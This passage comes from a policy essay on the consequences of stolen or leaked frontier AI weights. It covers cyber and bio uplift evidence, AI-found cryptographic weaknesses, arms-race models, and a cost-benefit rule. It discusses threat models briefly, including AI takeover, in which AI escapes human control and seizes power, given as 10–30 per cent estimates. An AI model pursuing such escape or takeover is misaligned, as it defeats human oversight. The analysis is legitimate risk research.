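| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But about three months of development had raised the success rate by almost 48 points, five times as much as the removal lowered it. Filtering training data seems to work fairly well for a whole field, such as hazardous biology, but Casper and colleagues had called it an open question whether filtering could remove an ability closely tied to a useful one. Moonshot AI's result suggests that it can't remove much of the ability to exploit software flaws, probably because finding flaws to repair them takes many of the same skills. As Maier notes, outsiders can't check the company's internal test.

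Moonshot AI says that open models should not extend what attackers can do, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Theft of the best closed model would give attackers more than this principle allows, and tests of the older Kimi K3 indicate how much more. NIST, the American standards agency, published results from its AI centre and the British AI Security Institute. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. TechInformed reported a larger difference on 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 gained control in none of the tasks, while the best American models did so in an average of 20. The testers had turned off the American models' outer safeguards, as a thief would.

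So a stolen model could do something in browser attacks that the best free model of the summer could not, though Kimi K3.1 Pro may since have closed part of that gap. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly tested model, open or closed, scored zero on its CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025. It found Kimi K3 much more reliable over long operations than earlier open models.

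Most criminals choose badly protected victims, and a free model is probably enough to attack them. A stolen frontier model would be more useful to a government that wants to break into a well-defended ministry. North Korea is in both groups, since it hacks for money as well as for intelligence.

### The biology trial

Biological weapons cause more alarm than hacking because a contagious disease could kill far more people and human bodies can't be patched like software. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much AI helps an untrained person. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and AI models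 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their safety filters, so the trial comes close to testing a stolen or leaked copy.

Access to AI did not significantly change the main result, which was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) did so, against five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. More of the AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), though chance could explain the difference. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. AI users also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show physical technique.

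The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The trial also made the work easier than it would be for a terrorist, who would have to find a laboratory and obtain the materials without attracting attention.

The age of the models is a bigger problem for anyone judging a theft today. The participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which often gave wrong genetic sequences. The researchers note that newer specialised tools make fewer such errors, and they warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial is fair evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices a virologist's skills, but it is little guide to what novices could do with a frontier model stolen in late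 2026.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, takes some comfort from Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups, in which the median number of deaths is zero. Even Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, failed in its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, despite having money and trained scientists. Alexander expects AI to make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective, and he expects governments to clamp down after the first small success. But he concedes that attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so there may be no small attack to serve as a warning.

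A hostile state faces fewer of the practical difficulties that defeated the cult and the novices. It can employ experienced biologists, buy equipment openly and protect the work from the police. Such a state could run a weapons programme without AI, as the Soviet Union did for decades. A stolen model might speed up the work or help design a weapon that existing vaccines don't protect against.

### Stealing a discovery along with the model

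In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately used unreleased models to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The statement does not name the affected methods. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

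Anyone who stole one of these models might be able to repeat the discovery without the researchers' notes. The thief could keep giving the model the same kind of problem, knowing from the announcement that there is something to find. This might still be hard, because the companies have not disclosed their methods or how much expert help the models needed. A spy who wanted only this one result would do better to steal a document, which is far smaller than a weights file. The model is worth more than the document because it might find further weaknesses that nobody has reported to a government.

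The discovery keeps its value until people stop using the affected cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to replace it in their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned, but many organisations will take longer. If the weaknesses let someone read encrypted messages, even a quick replacement will not protect messages sent before it, because intelligence services can record traffic now and decrypt it later.

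Published discoveries can help defenders. In July, Anthropic described two attacks that Mythos Preview had found, one on a proposed digital signature scheme called HAWK and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic could publish them because neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world was choosing new cryptography anyway. But this helps defenders only if they learn of the flaws first, and a thief with a copy of the model could find them earlier.

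The two companies also warn that developers outside the United States are doing such research. One of them might make the same discovery independently, in which case a theft would only give them access to it sooner. With cryptography, though, a year's difference could mean that most banks and governments had not yet switched to new encryption.

### EternalBlue and the Khan network

The US National Security Agency found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a secret hacking tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. A group called the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and posted it online on 14 April 2017, a month after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw. According to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, the agency had told Microsoft, but not the public, about the leak.

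A fix was released before the leak, but many users had not installed it. Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) counted more than 400,000 computers infected with one of the leaked tools before the best-known attack, WannaCry, began on 12 May. WannaCry locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It spread to about 150 countries and led British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Estimates of the damage run as high as $8 billion. In June, another program, NotPetya, used the same tool to spread from Ukraine to companies such as the shipping line Maersk. The White House put its damage at more than $10 billion.

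The United States blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. The worst damage from EternalBlue, the American tool used in both attacks, therefore came from governments, though they used a copy that anyone could download. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the loss to the US military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen", as Fortune (2017) reported. The comparison understates the problem, because a thief can fire a missile only once. A stolen AI model would be worse still, because it can look for new flaws, whereas EternalBlue stopped working on any computer once its owner installed one patch.

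The nuclear technology that Abdul Qadeer Khan stole took longer to spread. In the early 1970s, Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch firm that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. He copied the designs and the names of suppliers, and returned to Pakistan in 1975. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. By then Khan had built a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran and North Korea. The network later supplied Libya with centrifuge technology and drawings of a warhead. It collapsed after Western governments intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts in October 2003.

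Khan's career suggests that stolen technology may not stay with the state that stole it. An official may sell it even if his government wants to deny it to everyone else, though how much Pakistan's leaders knew about Khan's sales is still disputed. Stolen weights would be easier to sell than centrifuge designs. Libya never enriched a useful quantity of uranium with what it bought because it had few of the engineers and factories it needed, whereas a buyer of weights needs little more than a server and someone to set it up.

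But about 12 years passed between Khan's return to Pakistan and the first known sale to Iran. A corrupt official would have to sell stolen weights within months, before free models caught up, and a hurried sale is harder to hide.

### Do defenders gain as much?

One reply to these worries is that a stolen model gives attackers only the abilities that free models lack. A stolen model that can write convincing fraudulent emails, for example, adds almost nothing to the harm attackers can already do, because free models can write such emails too.

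Another reply is that defenders can use AI too. The outcome depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a capability available to everyone helps attackers more than defenders. In an August 2026 open letter, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the companies also said AI already gives defenders new ways to repair weaknesses that have accumulated for years. Moonshot AI likewise argues that open models help people check old software that rarely gets a security review.

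In software, much depends on who looks for flaws first. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, its maker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and repairing each one, and an attacker then has a 50 per cent chance of finding each flaw that remains. If all these chances are independent, the attacker has a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one usable flaw. If the maker's chance of repairing each flaw rises to 99 per cent, the attacker's chance of finding at least one falls to about 5 per cent. Defenders do even better if both sides use the same model, because the attacker will mostly find flaws that the maker has already repaired.

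Alexander's case for tolerating open-weight models relies on their lag of about six months, which gives defenders time to prepare before everyone has the same abilities. Events in 2026 partly support him, since Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws while open models were still well behind in hacking.

However, defenders who find a flaw still have to write a fix and get it installed. WannaCry struck two months after Microsoft released the fix, and at the end of 2018 millions of computers were still vulnerable to EternalBlue, the exploit it used. Six months is probably long enough for a cloud company but too short for a hospital with old machines that it can't easily switch off. Vaccines take even longer, because someone has to develop them, test them and get them to billions of people.

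Stealing a frontier model removes the six-month delay. If the thief takes it before release, an attacker may be using it before most defenders have access. Alexander also expects the public to demand a ban on open weights after the first serious attack. A ban can stop further publication, but it doesn't affect a copy that someone already holds illegally. If a foreign intelligence service uses the copy quietly, its victims may never learn that a stolen model was involved, in which case there would be no public outcry.

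Secret theft gives defenders nothing, because the owner already had the model. A public leak would help some defenders, but attackers would get the model on the same day. The benefit to defenders supports giving hospitals and software makers early access, as Anthropic did with its partners, but it is a poor reason to welcome a leak.

### Concentration as the price of enforcement

Some people conclude that a degree of concentrated power is necessary if attack is much easier than defence, an argument set out in the forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* Advanced AI might let people make cheap, enormously destructive weapons, and the cost of training such AI falls every year. Defenders have to prepare for every kind of weapon because an attacker can choose whichever one they neglected. Threats of retaliation can restrain a few governments, but not a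 large number of weapon holders, some of whom may be irrational. If each holder had a 1 per cent chance per year of starting a catastrophe, the annual risk would be about 2 per cent with two holders and 63 per cent with 100.

On this view, someone has to stop the technology from spreading before it becomes cheap, and whoever does so must be stronger than everyone else. According to the post, this will probably be the American and Chinese governments. Ordinary people could still use AI for medicine and most other work, but the authorities would first remove or monitor anything that could produce a weapon.

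*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, another forum post, argues that power would still become concentrated if AI were spread widely. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, means AI far more capable than people.) If everyone had AI that could invent new weapons, preventing disaster would require surveillance of every workshop and data centre, and whoever ran that surveillance would hold concentrated power. The author applies this argument only to future systems and thinks today's open-weight models probably make the world safer.

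The objection is that nobody could restrain the enforcer. A reply to the first post argues that ordinary people gained political rights partly because firearms let a peasant kill a knight, and that rulers who have nothing to fear from their subjects tend to abuse them. The reply's example is North Korea, where nuclear weapons protect the government from foreign attack but citizens have no comparable threat to use against it. The second post predicts that secure rulers will become kinder over time and puts the chance of a good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent. A critic summarised this as "the real dictatorship has never been tried". No ruler has ever been that secure, so the estimate is a guess that history can't settle, and even a 1 per cent chance of permanent tyranny over everyone is a large risk to accept on that basis.

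The reply's remedy, cheap weapons in many hands, is not convincing either. A rifle can be used against a particular tyrant, but an epidemic would kill the tyrant's subjects too, and probably more of them. But that doesn't mean one authority has to control all advanced AI. The case for enforcement is strongest for abilities that could kill millions and that nobody can defend against in time. The evidence on hacking doesn't show that attackers have such an advantage, since defenders who look for flaws first can remove most of them. The balance is less certain for biological weapons, but governments can also make them harder to produce, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to check their orders, which takes much less power than a monopoly on AI.

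Theft would undermine enforcement without giving the enforcer's citizens the check on its power that critics want. If an authority cannot protect its own weights, it cannot keep the technology from spreading, no matter how much power people have given it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest existing case of such a bargain. Since 1970 it has let five states keep their nuclear weapons while almost every other country has promised not to acquire any. It has probably helped to keep the number of nuclear states low. The five also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but all of them still have nuclear weapons more than 50 years later.

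## How theft changes a race between developers or states

Developers and governments that expect someone to steal their next model may spend less on building it, which would slow the race, or they may rush to use it while they are still ahead. The outcome depends mainly on how much compute the thief has, how accurately the rivals judge each other, whether they can check each other's promises, and whether the stolen model can do AI research.

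### When the winner's model can be copied

The incentive to race depends on how much better winning is than losing. Suppose a state values winning at 10 and losing at 0. If the loser can steal the winner's model within weeks and the two end up nearly equal, winning might be worth 6 and losing 4. The difference falls from 10 to 2, so the state has much less reason to spend money or take risks to be first.

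*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives theft as one reason why the first state to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at most mental work) may not gain a decisive advantage. In its revised table of payoffs, a state that races alone scores 3, the same as if neither state had raced, so starting a race gains it nothing. But the state left behind still scores 0, so a state that suspects its rival of racing will probably race too. Theft would weaken the incentive to race more if it also raised the loser's score, but it can do that only for a loser with good spies and enough chips.

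Jordan compared a world where anyone can steal any model with one where nobody can. He concluded that each improvement in security makes racing more attractive, because fewer outsiders can share in the result. He was therefore puzzled that investors were putting billions into OpenAI, whose models states could probably steal.

Secret thefts by states probably do little to reduce commercial spending, which pays for most frontier models. A spy agency isn't competing for OpenAI's customers, so OpenAI can make money from a model that China also has. Weak security would put investors off, though, if it led to frequent public leaks. Secret thefts matter more to governments that want AI for a military advantage.

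Jordan leaves misuse out of his comparison and says that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about misuse. He also suggests that companies that expected theft might not create dangerous abilities, much as Moonshot AI tried to limit the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it.

### Knowing what the rival has

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there that rivals may race harder when they can't steal from each other. He imagines two equally matched developers who each see a 30 per cent chance that the other is well ahead. If falling behind would be a disaster, each invests more to guard against it, sees the other doing the same, and invests still more. If each could examine the other's model, they would see that neither was ahead. Habryka guesses that the best outcome would be for major nations to have access to each other's models.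 He thinks this reassurance is a larger benefit than making victory less valuable, but he isn't confident that better security makes races worse overall.

A developer could instead let its rival use the model over the internet. Habryka doubts that this would reassure anyone, because the rival couldn't be sure that the model was the developer's best or that the developer hadn't weakened it. Stolen weights are more convincing because the owner didn't choose what to show. But the thief still doesn't know what the owner has trained since the theft, what it is training now, or whether it keeps a stronger model on an isolated network.

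The Cold War offers a partial test of his argument. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs helped to show in 1961 that it had very few. This ended the scare, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles because the military, Congress and the manufacturers had other reasons to continue the build-up. Satellites did make it possible to check compliance with the arms-control agreements of the 1970s.

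A reply to Habryka points out that stealing a rival's model, unlike counting its warheads, gives the thief a copy to use. More warheads also add little for a country that already has several thousand. By contrast, a model that can do AI research helps its holder build a better one, so anyone who declines to use it may fall behind a rival who does. The thief may be less afraid of the unknown, but both sides can now use the model to move faster.

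States can also use spying to support sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states can deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Deterrence requires each state to know what its rivals are building, so they recommend openness about data centres as well as spying. They also want states to keep weights away from terrorists and small pariah states.

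These aims conflict. Security strong enough to stop Chinese intelligence from stealing weights would also make it harder for China to see what an American project was doing, or to disrupt it quietly. China might then have to guess what the project was doing, and its remaining means of sabotage would be more violent. But a state that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its project, or to finish before anyone notices. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that pursuing a decisive weapon could tempt rivals to attack before it is ready.

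### How a theft uses up the leader's time

In the same discussion, Trevor Levin gave an example of how theft could make a race more dangerous. X and Y are rival companies or countries. X has a model that automates 90 per cent of AI research, and enough compute to train a much better model in four months and a superintelligent one in another four. Y has stolen X's model, and X knows about the theft. Y has a fifth of X's compute, so it needs 20 months for each step, or 40 months for both, compared with eight for X.

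If both sides knew these figures, X would have room to slow down. But neither is sure of them, so Levin gives each figure a range with an 80 per cent chance of containing the true value. He assumes that each side judges its own work more accurately than its rival's. He then treats the ranges of 5 to 80 months and 1 to 16 months as the time until one side or the other has superintelligence, but they cover only one of the race's two steps. If a side misjudges both steps by the same factor, the total times are twice as long.

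| Estimate | One step | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| X's estimate of its own work | 2 to 8 months | 4 to 16 months |
| Y's estimate of X's work | 1 to 16 months | 2 to 32 months |
| Y's estimate of its own work | 10 to 40 months | 20 to 80 months |
| X's estimate of Y's work | 5 to 80 months | 10 to 160 months |

The ranges for X and Y still overlap, so both sides can imagine Y winning. But X would have to be unusually slow and Y unusually fast, so Levin's phrase "easily possible" is too strong for the corrected figures. If each range follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and errors about X are unrelated to errors about Y, each side should put the chance of Y winning at about 9 per cent. If errors on the two steps are also unrelated, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. Even a 2 per cent chance could frighten X's leaders, who in the example think a rival's superintelligence would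 be only somewhat better than extinction.

Without the theft, Y would have matched X's model in about 18 months, with a range of 12 to 24. Levin calculates that in that case X could count on 17 months before Y had superintelligence (12 to match the model and 5 for the remaining work), compared with 5 months after the theft. Counting both steps, the figures are 22 months without the theft and 10 months with it.

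The theft still shortens X's lead by 12 months. If X devoted half its compute to safety research, its eight months of work would take 16. Without the theft, X could do this and still finish six months before Y, but after the theft it would risk losing. Levin adds that X would have less time to negotiate with Y and to work out how each could verify the other's promises. Without verification, a promise to spend half of one's compute on safety is worth little, since the side that breaks it gains an advantage.

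Preventing theft only preserves the lead X already has, so its benefit depends on how far behind Y is. An 18-month gap is much longer than the few months by which the best open-weight models now trail closed ones. If Y were only six months behind, X could count on 16 months without a theft, exactly as long as it would need if it spent half its compute on safety.

Compute matters even more. If Y had half of X's compute, Y's chance of winning on the same assumptions would rise from 9 to 28 per cent. With a twentieth, it would be below 1 per cent. X's advantage might also grow, because a developer with more chips can run more automated researchers, which may find ways to use those chips more efficiently, as *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests. But if the worry is how fast AI improves worldwide, Y's compute adds to the danger even if Y can't win,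 because after the theft a fifth more compute is available to run the best model and look for improvements to it.

Habryka's point about knowledge also applies here. If X could judge Y's progress as accurately as its own, it would lower its estimate of Y's chance of winning from 9 to about 2 per cent. But X learns nothing about Y from Y's theft, so it would need its own spies or an agreement that allowed inspections.

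Another participant describes how a theft could start such a race. For commercial reasons, a company with weak security builds a model that speeds up AI research tenfold. China steals the model, and the US government then secures the company. Later models are safe from theft, but China's research has also accelerated, so the United States has to race to stay ahead. If strong security had been ready earlier, the United States would have had a longer lead and a better position in negotiations. Habryka replies that he expects no protection against states by default.

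The sequence resembles AI 2027, a scenario of how advanced AI might develop. As *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes it, a foreign power obtains the weights of the fictional model Agent-2, which sets off a rush to copy the model and scale it up. Theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was also among the most common events in the simulated AI races in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Such exercises are evidence of what informed people expect, though players may steal more readily in a game than governments would in reality.

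All this assumes that the stolen model can do much of the work of AI research, since otherwise the theft would do little to shorten Y's path to the next model. Frontier models may now be able to do this. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic says it has met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, takes an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator, as substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away unless developers slow down.

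### Formal models of a race

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a simple mathematical model of an AI race that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability *s*. If it avoids disaster, it receives 1 and each loser receives 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much teams mind losing. If there is a disaster, everyone receives 0.

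Consider two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *d*. To overtake, the follower has to choose a safety level just below *s* − *d*, which is also what it can then expect to receive. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worthwhile when *s* − *d* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which means when *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. A leader who wants to stay ahead therefore can't choose a safety level above *d*/*e*. (If its lead is larger than *e*, it can be as safe as it likes.)

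Armstrong and his co-authors did not include theft, but it would change both the lead, *d*, and how much each team minds losing, *e*. Stealing the leader's model during the race reduces *d*. If both teams expect the loser to be able to copy the final model, they mind losing less, so *e* falls. With *d* at 0.4 and *e* at 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.5. If theft halves both numbers, the safety level stays the same. If it halves *e* but cuts *d* to 0.1, the safety level falls to 0.25 and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

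The same model counts against Habryka's hope that knowledge calms a race. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and *e* is 1. If neither team knows either team's capability, both choose a safety level of one half. If both teams know both capabilities, average safety falls to one third, so the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. This is because close races are common, and a leader that knows it is only just ahead has to give up almost all its precautions. But each team in the model chooses only once, so neither can respond to what the other does, whereas Habryka's developers do respond to each other.

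*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a race in which firms can stop. A firm that stops stays at its current level, while its rival continues until it learns of the stop and then decides when to stop too. Transparency in the model means how quickly the rival learns of the stop. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes the main results. They depend on trust, meaning how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational enough to stop. With low trust, the firms always race until disaster. With intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

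More transparency doesn't always help, because when trust is intermediate, faster news can make a firm wait for proof that its rival has stopped before it stops itself. If both wait, neither stops. Stopping becomes the better choice for both again only when news arrives quickly enough. A spy with continuing access to a rival's network could supply news that quickly, but a single stolen file could not, because it doesn't show whether the rival is still training.

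*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two more recent models. In the first, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can race indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, so knowledge of the rival helps, as Habryka expects. In the second, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing an industry among more developers shifts more of its fixed resources towards speed. A theft would have that effect if it created another serious competitor, but not if the thief were a state without enough chips to compete.

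Models reach conflicting results about the effect of information on a race because they allow different responses. If a team can only adjust its own precautions, knowing that the race is close makes it less careful. If rivals can slow down in return for each other's restraint, information lets each check whether the other is slowing down. Theft is more likely to calm a race between governments that are already willing to limit themselves.

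### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks the United States to slow AI development without stopping it. He rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen this period. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. It can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

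The proposal assumes that the United States is far enough ahead of China to slow down. A federal law would slow all the American companies, so none would fall behind another by obeying it, but it would not bind China. Parekh reports Amodei's own estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

The waiting period would probably slow progress less than its length suggests, because researchers could continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, even though it would apply to each new model. They estimate a 37-day delay for Anthropic's 14-day version. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would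 delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five. Both calculations use forecasting models from Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, and he describes his figures as highly uncertain.

A lead of six to twelve months leaves room for a delay of four or five, unless China steals the new model. If a spy copied the weights on the first day of a 90-day wait, Chinese researchers could use them immediately, while the owner's researchers would have to wait three months. In Levin's example, a 90-day wait before each step would lengthen X's work from eight months to at most 14. X would still finish eight months before Y's earliest likely finish, but if the weights were stolen, Y might finish four months before X.

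A developer that waits therefore has to secure its weights first, or at least during the wait. Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January 2027, partly to protect their weights better. Constantin quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland calculates that the postponement alone would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues. If he is right, the main value of the postponement is the security and safety work that Anthropic does in the meantime.

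Amodei's critics disagree about whether the United States' lead over China is long enough for adequate precautions. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far more than any lead over China allows, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts Amodei's reply that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China, such as tighter controls on chips. Those controls would also limit what China could do with a stolen model. If a few months of extra caution are enough, protecting the weights may preserve enough of the lead to allow them, but even perfect security would not provide enough time if safety requires years.

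An agreement with China would need a way to check that both sides were waiting. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of each new version of a model. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The hash would identify the weights without revealing them, so the auditor would not hold another copy that someone could steal. But this would not detect a model the developer had never registered, or a stolen copy running secretly in another country's data centre.

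## Which effect dominates under which assumptions

The same leak can make a coup less likely, an epidemic more likely and a race between states more dangerous. Deciding whether it does more good than harm requires measuring these effects on the same scale. Most of the numbers will be guesses, but writing them down shows which guess the answer depends on.

### A break-even rule

A leak or theft helps on balance if

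*p* × *r* × *C* > *m* × *D* + *R*

Here *p* is the chance that whoever controls the model would use it to seize lasting power, *r* is the fraction of *p* that the leak removes, and *C* is the loss if someone seizes lasting power. On the other side, *m* is the added chance of a catastrophe because more people have the model, *D* is the loss from that catastrophe, and *R* is the added loss from racing.

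Suppose *p* is 5 per cent and *r* is 20 per cent. The leak then lowers the chance of a lasting seizure of power by one percentage point, from 5 to 4 per cent. If a catastrophe would be equally bad, the leak does no net harm only if diffusion and racing together add no more than one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would be twice as bad, the limit is half a point.

Davidson guessed that *p* was 10 per cent in the United States. He told AXRP that he had in mind a couple of uncertain steps, such as a company head deciding to do something outrageous and the plan then working. Two steps at about 40 per cent each give 16 per cent, which he treated as roughly 10. He added that the figure should perhaps be higher, because either a company or a head of state could try. If each step had a 20 per cent chance, the result would be 4 per cent.

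An *r* of 20 per cent is high for a single leak, because a leak helps mainly against a plotter who relies on exclusive access. Suppose half of all attempts rely on it, a quarter of leaks come in time, and opponents with a copy stop one attempt in five. Then *r* is 2.5 per cent, and the leak lowers the chance of a lasting seizure by only an eighth of a percentage point. A value of 20 per cent makes more sense if every important model leaks. The value could also be negative, for example if a theft leads the government to merge its AI companies into one project that is easier to capture.

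The size of *C* relative to *D* depends partly on how long each loss would last. Davidson considers AI-enabled coups more important than AI-enabled bioterrorism, though he said he had not compared them in depth. He argued that many people want power and would hold on to it, while few want to kill everyone, and a biological weapon would be unlikely to kill everyone. Davidson and colleagues add that one person taking over the world might be even worse than AI taking over. Someone who expects dictatorships to collapse eventually, as they have in the past, would choose a smaller *C*.

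### Putting numbers on an epidemic

Researchers have tried hardest to estimate *m* and *D* for human-caused epidemics. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI that would let a further 10 per cent of science graduates make viruses as complex as influenza and help them plan attacks. It concludes that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15 per cent to 1 per cent. That rise would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

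Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives a much higher figure in *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, a forum post from June 2025. He expects roughly 100,000 deaths a year if companies publish models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of one by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would account for only 30,000 deaths a year, so the rest of his estimate must come from a larger increase or from worse pandemics.

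The 46 experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gave probabilities in the same range. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.25 per cent if AI let half of all non-experts make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 per cent if developers kept weights closed and stopped users from bypassing safeguards, and if DNA manufacturers had to screen customers and orders. A leak would remove the developers' protections but not the DNA screening.

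Forecasters have made large errors in both directions on this subject. Most of the experts in that survey thought AI would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 forecasters about the 2025 biology trial. Their median forecast was that 27 per cent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only about 5 per cent did. After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They said they would raise it to 0.7 per cent if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

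Comparing deaths with lost freedom requires a value judgement. Suppose someone considers the permanent loss of self-government in a large country as bad as 10 million deaths, and a leak gives the public a dangerous ability six months before free models would have. The leak would then cause 6,000 additional expected deaths on the lower estimate and 50,000 on Greenblatt's. If *p* is 5 per cent, *r* would have to exceed 1.2 per cent to outweigh the 6,000 deaths, or 10 per cent to outweigh the 50,000. The 2.5 per cent calculated above for a single leak is enough on the lower estimate but not on Greenblatt's, before counting any effect on racing.

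Racing could easily matter more than epidemics. Davidson puts the chance of AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and seize power, at about 10 per cent, and Greenblatt at about 30 per cent. If an AI takeover would be as bad as a human one, a theft that raised Davidson's figure from 10 to 11 per cent would cancel the entire benefit in the first example. A secret theft by a state probably adds little to *m*, because the state keeps the copy to itself, but it may add a lot to *R*.

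### Whom does withholding a model delay?

The rule treats diffusion as a single added risk, though a leak gives some people much more than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as spy agencies and organised criminals, can steal a closed model, distil it or find a foreign equivalent. Defenders, such as small hospitals and the volunteers who maintain free software, often can't do any of these. Opportunists misuse whatever is easy to get.

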